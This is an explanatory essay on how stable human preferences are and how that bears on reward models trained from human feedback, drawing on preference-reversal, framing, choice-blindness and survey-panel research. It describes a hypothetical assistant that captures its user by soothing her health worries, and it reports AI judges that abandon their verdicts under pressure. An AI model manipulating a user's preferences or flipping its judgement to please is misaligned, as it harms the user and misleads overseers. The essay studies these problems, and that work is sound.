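# How stable human preferences are, how addiction and manipulation capture them, and what this means for AI that learns from human feedback

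## What a stable preference is and how AI systems learn from judgements

Developers train chatbots and similar AI systems partly on human judgements. People compare or rate a system's answers, and training makes the system more likely to give the kind of answer they rated well. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It takes from economics and decision theory the idea that a person has preferences, meaning a ranking of options that the person may state or show by choosing, or that others may infer. It also assumes that the preference behind a judgement given today will still hold when the system acts on it. Psychologists have doubted this for decades, and the doubt matters more when people talk every day with a system that can change what they prefer.

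Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a case in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food. Which request should the assistant follow?

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, has a rule that seems to cover this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that ranks instructions from the company, developers and users. Both of Alice's instructions come from her, so this ranking doesn't decide between them. Within one level, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones, and then later ones over earlier ones. Read literally, this means Alice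 gets her burger. This is a reasonable default, since people often change their minds and few would want a machine to hold them to last month's resolutions. But Alice expected the later request, and her first request was about it. The rule also doesn't account for why she changed her mind, and most of what follows depends on that reason.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard pipeline starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. Annotators, many of them paid contractors, then see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, people find it far easier to judge answers than to write good ones. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others an eight-point scale with no tie.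 Developers usually reduce either scale to a record of which answer won, which doesn't show whether the winner was any good. Ordinary users also supply judgements by pressing a thumbs-up or choosing between two replies in a chat window.

Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how well people would judge the answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

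Human labels are no longer the only source of such scores. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check the answer directly, and AI models now produce many of the comparisons that people used to make. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the feedback used to train the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the question about human judgement remains, because developers who replace human raters with a model still assume that human ratings measure something stable.

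Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The score difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds that annotators choose A. If they choose A 75% of the time, the odds are 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1, so the fitted difference is ln 3, about 1.1. A 50% rate gives a difference of zero, and a 90% rate gives ln 9, about 2.2. Adding ten to every score leaves every prediction the same, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

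The formula returns 1.1 however that 75% arises. One annotator may waver and pick A three times in four. Three annotators in four may always pick A while the fourth always picks B. Or everyone may pick A during the first three quarters of a shift and B once they are tired.

The final training step can then turn a mild preference for A into a consistent choice of A. If β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model, the policy that best balances score against penalty multiplies that model's odds of giving A rather than B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 0.1, a score difference of ln 3 multiplies those odds by 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves toward it, and the model will now give A nearly every time, whatever the reasons behind the annotators' 75% preference.

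The pipeline therefore assumes that the person has a preference, that the task measures it, and that it doesn't change. Ghafouri and colleagues state the first two assumptions in almost these words, and add the assumption that pooling many annotators recovers the true signal when they disagree. The assumption that preferences don't change comes from the mathematics. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call the preference a stable target, meaning that for any prompt, one answer has some fixed probability of beating another, and each label is a noisy draw from that probability. Another chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces this assumption to control engineering, where the same action in the same state is supposed to earn the same reward. He points out that reward modelling also treats an annotator's long series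 of labels as independent, although preferences may shift during the labelling.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1947 that a single numerical utility scale can represent a person's choices if those choices obey a few axioms, including that the person can rank any two options and that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Even if that is true, a model can be useful when its axioms are only roughly right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the measurement assumptions are a fair approximation when annotators agree on what they are rating, already hold views on it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. These conditions are probably met when annotators choose between a clear answer and a garbled one, but may well not be when they choose between two ways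 of comforting a grieving person.

Annotators can answer consistently and still rate the wrong thing. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean consoling, each may repeat their own ratings year after year, and asking them again won't reveal that they interpret the word differently.

### What it means for a preference to hold still

A preference is stable across wordings if it doesn't change when the same options are described differently. Alice might be offered the same plate as "the lighter meal" one day and "the smaller meal" another. If her answer depends on the adjective, or on which option appears first on the screen, a reward model fitted to her answers will partly reflect how the options were presented.

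A preference is stable across time if a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Researchers call the degree of agreement between the two answers test-retest reliability. What a changed answer means depends on how much time has passed. A change after ten minutes suggests a slip or a weak opinion, while a change after five years may only mean that the person's life has changed.

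Preferences also depend on a person's state, such as how hungry, tired or frightened they are. Alice may predictably rank the same two meals one way after lunch and the opposite way at eleven at night. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk include this in the Bradley-Terry formula by letting the score depend on the rater's state, so that the reward model fits an average over the states the raters were in. Suppose an annotator prefers a careful answer to a soothing one 75% of the time when rested, but only 25% of the time when worn out. With equal numbers of rested and worn-out labels, the average is 50% and the fitted difference in scores is zero, which implies indifference even though the annotator has a preference in each state. If four in five labels come from worn-out hours, the average falls to 35% and the difference is about −0.6, so the reward model scores the soothing answer higher.

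Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that collecting more labels would not remove a shift that persistently pushes judgements in the same direction, even if every annotator works alone. More data would help if annotators' states varied independently and scattered evenly around a stable preference, because their effects would then average out like ordinary noise. They present this as a hypothesis about annotation work, propose a plan for testing it, and do not claim that any particular model is affected.

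The remaining kind of stability is whether a preference persists once the person has experienced the thing judged. People often rank options they have never tried. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he took it up. Until then, he could state the same ambition in any wording, on any day and in any mood. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) raises the same concern about RLHF, where annotators judge an answer soon after reading it and mostly without acting on it. A tenant might like a draft letter to her landlord, then lose her deposit because of it. She could honestly rate the letter highly before sending it and poorly once she knew what it did.

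A preference can have one of these kinds of stability without the others, and having all of them would still not show that it deserves to be satisfied. A smoker may choose a cigarette every morning for twenty years, however anyone phrases the question, and wish the whole time that he did not. People with an addiction can even keep wanting something after they have stopped liking it.

### Why an answer changes

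Alice's assistant has logged two entries, "refuse" and then "order". At least four explanations fit them, and a learning system should treat each one differently.

Suppose she meant to tap the salad bar and hit the burger chain listed underneath. This is random error, and more data reduces its effect. If the true rate of choosing A is 75%, a sample of 100 independent comparisons will typically miss it by about four percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by less than half a point. More data does not remove the effect of slips entirely. If one label in ten is flipped at random, the observed rate settles at 70% however large the sample, and the score difference shrinks from 1.1 to about 0.85. But the better answer still scores higher, and training methods that allow for noisy labels can correct the difference.

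Or suppose Alice had no particular view about dinner until the assistant showed her a menu with a large photograph of a burger at the top. She did want the burger she ordered, but she formed that preference on the spot from what was in front of her, and another menu would have produced another order. Behavioural scientists call this a constructed preference. Collecting a thousand more choices from the same menu would only measure the photograph's effect more precisely. The system should instead vary the menu and see which choices stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a genuine weak preference that developers can defensibly train on, provided that the variation comes from real considerations that matter more on some occasions than on others. If the variation comes from the order of the options, the model should not learn it.

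Non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion, are at the far end of this range. Alice has no opinion about the delivery app's new typeface, but if asked to score it out of ten, she will say seven to be polite. Her score doesn't reflect a preference, so it makes sense to discard it or to give her a "no opinion" button.

In another version her test results come back clear, she talks to her doctor, and she decides that a burger on Fridays belongs in the life she wants. She endorses this change of mind, so the new judgement should replace the old one. An assistant that averaged the two would refuse half her orders, which she has never wanted. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Moral Change or Noise?* that giving more weight to recent choices could suit a legitimate change, while noise-robust training suits random fluctuation. A developer who mistakes one for the other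 makes the system worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. That is good advice if the annotators are getting tired, but if they have become better judges of the answers, returning them to their first month's standards throws away what they learned.

The last story about Alice is Carroll and colleagues' own. Her assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her. She eats badly, feels no guilt, and truthfully says she is satisfied, though this would have horrified her when she made her first request. This is an example of capture, in which an influence secures a person's approval without serving what they would endorse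 on reflection. One cause of capture is manipulation, which is influence that exploits a weakness in someone's judgement.

Remedies that work elsewhere fail against capture because the data look excellent. Alice's ratings are high and consistent, so noise-robust training has nothing to remove. They may well stay the same however the questions are worded. Giving extra weight to recent choices favours the judgements that the assistant has shaped. To avoid this, a system needs evidence that its own influence has not produced, such as what Alice said before she began using it, or what she says after some weeks without it. It also has to stop treating her approval as sufficient proof that it has served her well.

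Deferring to the earlier Alice is also risky. A system that optimises for the preferences a person had at the start will resist changes she has good reason to make, a problem Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. The Alice who recovered and the Alice whom the assistant soothed both want the burger, and both are glad that they changed. They differ in how they changed. Philosophers and AI researchers still dispute which ways of changing are legitimate, and the order log does not record how either Alice changed. Keswani and colleagues regard this gap as a basic limitation of learning from choices that following people for longer does not remove, and they want systems to ask people for their reasons as well.

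## Laboratory experiments: how the way of asking changes the answer

In the late 1960s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, noticed that when people chose between gambles, or rated how attractive each one was, they went mostly by the chances of winning. When they put a price on a gamble, they went mostly by the size of the prize. If that was right, it should be possible to build a pair of gambles where the same person would choose one but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic built dozens of such pairs and tested them in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971).

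In one pair, the safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Over many plays, it returns an average of $3.95 per play (0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1). The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, which averages $3.94, almost the same as the safe bet.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet they would rather play in pairs like this one. After about an hour of other work, they imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot in 88% of cases. Of the students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. This mismatch between choice and price is called preference reversal. The opposite mismatch, choosing the long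 shot but pricing the safe bet higher, occurred in only 3% of all cases, compared with 42% for the expected one.

Careless answers would produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated what carelessness alone would produce. Their model assumes that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, that this one preference governs both tasks, and that the student slips at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Under these assumptions, the proportions observed in the first experiment imply that p(1 − p) is 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. At p = 0.5, which gives the nearest possible value, the two kinds of mismatch should be equally common, but one was about fourteen times as common as the other. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. They marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and their preferences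 were as strong when they reversed as when they didn't.

In another experiment, 66 students named the most they would pay for a bet, rather than the least they would sell it for. They stopped grossly overpricing the long shots, and reversals fell to 27% of cases, compared with 13% for the opposite mismatch. In a further experiment, 14 students played for real winnings on a roulette wheel, after long instructions on why it was in their interest to state their true price. They answered every question three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Reversals still occurred in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for the opposite mismatch.

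Lichtenstein and Slovic explain this by suggesting that someone setting a price starts with the prize, because it is already a sum of money, and adjusts downward for the chance of losing, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. The second experiment supports this account. Making the long shot's prize larger relative to the safe bet's raised the price students set for the long shot but not how often they chose it, while changing the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

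Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino who were gambling with their own money. Economists were unconvinced, and two of them, David Grether and Charles Plott, ran experiments openly designed to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics (*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, 1979). Reversals persisted under all of their controls, as Collins and James (2015) note. Grether and Plott even found more reversals when real money was at stake, though later theorists have questioned the measure used in that comparison.

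Lichtenstein's transcript of an interview with one of the roulette players shows how a reversal can seem to the person making it. The player had chosen the safe bet, worth at most 400 points, all three times. His final price for it was 400 points, and his final price for the long shot was 550. Lichtenstein showed him what would happen if he acted on all his answers. He would buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet because he would rather play that, and then sell her the safe bet for 401. He would have neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could start again. He saw the trap before she finished, but he couldn't find an answer he wanted to change. He said that cutting the price of the long shot to 399 would make him "look rational", but that it wasn't what the bet was worth to him, and he would still be happier playing the safe one.

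Of the 11 players interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing about the trap, and two refused to change. The nine may have changed their answers because people have a consistent preference that they reach on reflection, or because students will make their answers consistent for an experimenter who, by the paper's own account, became more and more directive.

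A learning system that infers this player's preferences from his choices scores the safe bet higher, while one that uses his prices scores the long shot higher, and each fits its data perfectly. Pooling the players' data doesn't resolve the conflict. The roulette players chose the safe bet 57% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a score difference of 0.29 in its favour. They gave the long shot the higher price 70% of the time, a difference of 0.86 in the other direction. An assistant trained on the choice-based scores would recommend safe bets to these 14 people, and one trained on the price-based scores would recommend long shots.

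### Scoring AI answers and comparing them

Pricing a bet is unusual because the answer is in money, as is the prize. Ratings of how attractive the bets were followed the odds, as choices did, so the casino result does not mean that every numerical scale disagrees with every comparison. Whether scores and comparisons of AI answers disagree is a separate question, which matters to developers because they can collect either.

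In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had crowd workers judge 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model of that time. Some workers scored each answer alone from 1 to 7, while others saw both answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The two methods gave different results for 59% of the pairs, the figure that the abstract and later discussion tend to quote. In most of those cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. Two answers that both score 6 out of 7 count as a tie, even though a worker who sees them side by side may well prefer one.

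Even the 14% is hard to interpret as preference reversal, because 13 workers scored the answers and a different 13 compared them, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic observed reversals within the same person. Some of the disagreement must be ordinary disagreement between people, since workers comparing the same answers matched their colleagues' majority verdict only about 63% of the time, even with half credit for near misses involving ties. Bansal and colleagues also asked a single AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, for both kinds of judgement, and it was inconsistent on 58% of pairs, with opposite winners in 9%.

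Their more troubling result came after training. They built one reward model from GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another from its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-based system raised the win rate by 11 percentage points and the score-based system raised it by 5. When people scored the answers one at a time, the two systems did about equally well. So which training method looks better to a developer may depend on how the evaluators were asked.

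More recent studies have had people both score and compare the same material, and comparisons have done well. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five art experts did both with the same paintings. Their rankings agreed more closely when based on comparisons than on scores in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and quality tested. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal work, comparisons distinguished stronger answers from weaker ones better than scoring against a detailed rubric did. They were also faster, taking a median of under two minutes versus almost five.

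Agreement among judges is a good sign only if they agree about the right thing. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested AI judges and found that comparing answers side by side gives more weight to small, often irrelevant differences such as tone. When two answers are equally sound, a judge who has to name a winner will look for something else that differs. If every judge notices that one answer is friendlier, they will agree almost perfectly, and the reward model will learn to reward friendliness. *JudgmentBench* addressed a similar worry about length by rewriting some of the weaker answers so that the longer answer in a pair became the shorter one, then asking annotators to judge again. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* uses both formats, taking the order from comparisons and the scale from those ratings on which the experts agree.

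### Wording and arbitrary numbers

Framing experiments change only how the options are described, whereas changing the format gives people a different task. The best-known framing experiment is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They told students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

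Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants, as part of a replication project published in 2014. People again gambled more when they read about deaths, though the effect was roughly half as large as the original. Researchers disagree about what it shows. The psychologist David Mandel pointed out that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions differ in meaning, and in his experiments the effect vanished when he wrote "exactly 200". Others have added such clarifications and still found the effect. Either way, developers collecting judgements from similar annotators with similar values would train a cautious adviser if they used the "saved" wording and a bold one if they used the "deaths" wording.

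The evidence on anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate or price, is less settled. In the classic experiment, described in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had 55 business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of several products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of the purchases were real. The fifth of the students with the highest digits would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet almost everybody would pay more for the better of two wines. The students' answers were consistent relative to one another, but the overall level depended on a number unrelated to the goods.

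Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure and found very weak effects with ordinary consumer goods and none with lotteries. A later meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found a moderate average effect on stated prices. Anchors can probably shift what people say they would pay, especially for things they have never bought, but this evidence doesn't justify assuming an effect as large as the one with the keyboard. The 2003 result suggests a risk for RLHF. An annotator's scores may be consistent with one another without their general level being meaningful, because the first few ratings of the day may have set it. Comparisons avoid this problem because raising both scores equally doesn't change which response wins.

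### Whether practice uncovers a steady preference

Students answering odd questions for the first time might not be a fair test of whether people have stable preferences. In 1996 Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversals seventeen years earlier, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but have to find out what they are. On this view, their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive. With repetition, real incentives and feedback, they settle on choices that reflect what they want, so framing effects would come from inexperience.

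There is good evidence from markets that experience makes these inconsistencies less common. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Grether and Cox had people make repeated decisions with incentives and feedback, both in markets and outside them. According to Collins and James, this reduced the number of reversals. In some later experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, as one would expect from plain error. John List's 2003 study of collectors at a sports-card show looked at a related anomaly, people's reluctance to part with something merely because they have been given it. He gave each person one of two items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary collectors did, compared with nearly half of professional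 dealers.

In a 2010 laboratory experiment, Engelmann and Hollard first made some participants trade away what they held in a series of exchanges. When these participants later had a free choice, they were no longer reluctant to trade. This partly answers the objection that people who cling to their possessions may not become dealers, or may not last as dealers.

So practice can remove some inconsistencies, but it is harder to show that people had the resulting consistent answers all along. A trader who loses money whenever his prices and choices conflict has a reason to make them agree, and he could do it by changing either one. The roulette player faced this decision and didn't know which answer to give up. The casino patrons are also a problem for the hypothesis, since they presumably had plenty of practice at gambling and still reversed their preferences. They had not, however, practiced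 against someone who could spot the mismatch between their prices and choices and profit from it.

Annotators also get a lot of practice, but with a different kind of feedback. A dealer who misjudges a card finds out when he tries to sell it, whereas an annotator who approves the tenant's letter to her landlord never hears whether the tenant got her deposit back. Any feedback the annotator gets is likely to be about whether the label matched the guidelines or other people's labels. That will make annotators more alike, and possibly faster, but there is no particular reason to think it helps them discover what they or anyone else would want from the answer. Plott's hypothesis is therefore most convincing for repeated decisions whose results the chooser experiences, which much of what people ask a chatbot for does not involve.

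### Justifying a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden reported that people may not even know what they have chosen. The experimenter showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People objected on the spot to only 13% of these switches. In the other cases many explained why they liked the face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) takes the 13% figure as the starting point for the study of AI feedback described below.

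In a similar experiment, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a survey on moral questions, and participants caught between a third and a half of the reversals straight away. People are evidently harder to fool about opinions they care about, though many still argued for the opposite of what they had ticked.

Later work by the same group found that the trick can change people's later choices. In a study published in 2014, people who wrongly believed they had picked a face became more likely to pick it when they saw the pair again. In an earlier study, experimenters secretly reversed people's answers about political issues before a Swedish election, which shifted how they intended to vote. Nobody had argued with them or offered them anything. Apparently people treat a record of their own choices as evidence about what they like. If Alice had no strong view of her own and her assistant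 told her that she usually enjoys the burger place, she might come to agree and sincerely want to order from there next time.

### Swapped answers in AI feedback

Wu adapted the method to the task that RLHF annotators do. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and picked the better of two AI answers. On half of the trials they then had to explain their choice with only the selected answer on the screen, but on four of those trials the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Wu's 95% interval of 86% to 94% treats the 200 trials as independent. All the detections came from 11 people, and an interval that allowed for this would be wider.

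Participants counted as detecting a swap only if they said that the answer on the page was not the one they had picked. Criticising the answer was not enough. Nine people who raised no objection during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. As paid workers, they may have been reluctant to tell a researcher that the website was broken.

The explanations are more informative than the headline figure of 91%. Wu used AI models to sort them by which answer they described, and checked the results by hand. In 42 of the 200 cases, people gave reasons that fitted only the substituted answer. One participant had picked a careful explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the substitute, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". In 71 cases the explanation was too vague to place ("Good response. I like it"). In another 69, the reasons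 fitted the answer people had originally chosen. They had apparently not read the new text closely and were still defending their original choice. So only about a fifth of the swaps clearly led people to adopt a position they hadn't taken.

Developers who distrust human annotators might turn to AI judges, so Wu ran 15 models from eight companies through a similar procedure. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the answer it had rejected, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. This test is much easier than the human one, because the model can reread its original choice in the conversation.

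In a harder version, Wu had the models state their first choice without giving reasons. The surge in blindness from near zero to over 50% described in the paper's abstract occurred in only one model, DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance of false statements rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, while six still caught nearly every false statement with or without their earlier reasons. These results don't support a general claim that AI judges only match text. Pressure had a far larger and more uniform effect. When the researcher correctly recalled the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median rate of giving in was 91% across 13 models. A coding error spoiled this condition for the other two. Most of the 15 models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer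 apply. Still, a judge that changes its verdict because someone disagrees is a poor source of labels, even if it remembers what it said.

In the third experiment, Wu tested how much mislabelling a reward model can tolerate. Wu trained two small models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the HH-RLHF comparisons after reversing a random share of the labels, and measured the reward signal by the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Reversing 16% of the labels halved that gap for the smaller model, while halving it for the larger model took 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs whose labels were left intact where the model scored the preferred answer higher, fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

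Wu presents this as a hidden failure, and a developer who watched only accuracy would miss it. But random flips shrink score differences without changing which answer scores higher, which is all that accuracy measures. The Bradley-Terry formula even predicts roughly the size of the loss. With 16% of labels flipped, the score difference for a pair on which 90% of annotators prefer A falls from 2.2 to 1.2. A smaller difference doesn't necessarily do much harm, either. In the example from the previous section, with a penalty of 0.1, training on half the original difference of ln 3 still multiplies the odds of answer A by 243, instead of 59,000. The developer could restore the original strength by halving the penalty.

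Wu also had the damaged reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers, and judged their choices with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, though the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more candidates to choose from. The experiments on training with gameable feedback examine this false appearance of progress further. But reversing half of all labels at random makes the labels themselves random, so there was nothing left to learn. Accuracy also fell by 17 points, to the level of chance, which no developer would overlook.

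Errors that aren't random are more dangerous. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. If people are most easily swayed on close calls, as seems likely, their errors will fall where they do the most damage. But this test is harsher than indecision, because it reversed all of the close labels, while annotators with no real preference would get about half of them "wrong". Only a bias that all the annotators shared, such as a preference for longer answers, would come close to reversing them all. Length did become more important as the labels got worse. In the smaller model, its correlation with the score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

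The 91% rate of unnoticed swaps measures how well people monitor what happens to their choices afterwards, not how many labels are wrong. People who miss a swap may still have had a good reason for their original choice. So even though it takes only 16% bad labels to halve the signal, the two results together don't show that RLHF is in serious trouble. In an ordinary pipeline, nobody swaps anything. The system stores the label when the annotator clicks, and anything the annotator is later talked into saying about it doesn't change the stored label.

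Such an estimate would require asking the participants to choose again, which Wu leaves for future work. When asked again, someone whose choice was arbitrary should pick the other answer about half the time. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI answers again after three days. They agreed with themselves in 68% of cases overall, but in only 59% of those where they had called one answer slightly better. Close calls may therefore be little better than guesses, while clear preferences are a good deal steadier. The swaps are a reason to distrust the written explanations that some developers collect with labels, because people can give a fluent reason for either answer. They also suggest that if an interface shows annotators their past choices, or lets a chatbot summarise what a user prefers, a mistake in that record could change the next choice.

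## Repeated measurement: whether people give the same answer twice

Researchers asked the same sample of Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers in 1964. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse concluded that many people had answered despite having no opinion, even on issues that politicians had fought over for years, and the term "non-attitudes" originally referred to these answers.

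People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better. Converse proposed that part of the public never changed their answers while the rest answered at random. This fitted the answers almost perfectly on one question, which asked whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. He estimated that fewer than a fifth of the public had a real opinion on it. The other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had truly changed their minds.

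In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen estimated instead that nearly all of the shifting came from vague questions and vague answer options. For example, if a voter firmly wants public housing and private power stations, a question that mentions both leaves her guessing which one to answer, and she may guess differently two years later.

### How much error a changed answer implies

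Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion on a yes-or-no question, but each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Two answers from the same person disagree if exactly one of them is wrong. Either could be the wrong one, so this happens 2p(1 − p) of the time. For 20% of people to change their answer, p has to be about 0.11, or one wrong answer in nine. The 35% disagreement that Converse found would require an error rate of about 23%.

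But 35% of people would also change their answer if 30% always gave the same answer and the other 70% tossed a coin, since half of the coin-tossers would give a different answer the second time. A third interview doesn't settle which explanation is right. If someone with a fixed opinion says yes and then no, exactly one of those answers is a mistake, and it is equally likely to be the first or the second. The order of the answers therefore doesn't help predict the third, so this person looks like a coin-tosser.

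Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that two interviews are not enough to separate real changes of opinion from random fluctuation, but that panels with three and five interviews suggest almost all the change in people's answers is random. This rules out the explanation that many people really changed their minds, but leaves open whether the people whose answers fluctuate have opinions.

Converse had anticipated the complaint that his questions were unclear. He found that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much steadier answers on that issue, so the questions were apparently clear enough for people who cared. Later comparisons between politically knowledgeable people and everyone else support his argument less, since the differences in stability are often small and sometimes absent.

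If Achen is right that single answers are mostly a steady opinion plus independent error, averaging several questions on the same subject should cancel much of the error. When one question has a correlation of r between interviews, the average of k equally good questions should have a correlation of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.4 and ten questions, that is 0.87. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder tried this with American surveys and found that averaging made people's policy views look far more stable. Critics reply that answers to a single question about party loyalty can be as stable as a scale of 25 policy questions, which is odd if single questions are inherently noisy. People seem to hold some opinions more firmly than others, even after correcting for error.

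In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) reject both explanations. They asked people to choose between two candidates described by a list of attributes, then repeated the same question a few questions later. This left people almost no time to change their minds, and checks suggested that they didn't remember seeing the question before. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. Jenke and King also rewrote four questions from a major election study to remove known faults. Two of the new versions produced slightly more changed answers and two slightly fewer, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

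They attribute much of the instability to randomness in the way people decide. They tested this by telling people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asking them to vote for four offices. Anyone trying to get the better candidate as often as possible should pick A all four times, yet 45% of people followed no such fixed rule in the first version, and the average across eight versions was about half. This shows that many people don't simply choose the likelier option, but someone who splits their votes may be hedging, or may think that one office in four should go to B. The candidates were invented, so the 23% is a better guide to judgements on unfamiliar material, such as an annotator's comparison of two new AI answers, than to opinions people have held for years.

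Jenke and King use the same formula, 2p(1 − p), but their p is the chance that a person picks a given option, and neither option has to be a mistake. Someone who picks A 89% of the time contradicts herself about 20% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns her choices into a score difference of about 2.1 in A's favour. A reward model can easily handle this kind of wavering. If five annotators share a preference and each independently gets it wrong 11% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But the same 20% disagreement would arise if 40% of annotators answered at random and the other 60% never wavered, and then nearly half the labels would contain no information about anyone's preference.

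### Steady values and unsteady choices

People look much steadier when researchers ask about their general values. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years, asking how important they found things such as tradition, equality and influence over others. Those who rated a value highly compared with other people mostly still did so three years later. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) found considerable stability of this kind over eight years among young adults in Italy, even though the average importance of some values changed as they got older. A high correlation means that people kept their places relative to one another, but they could all still have moved in the same direction.

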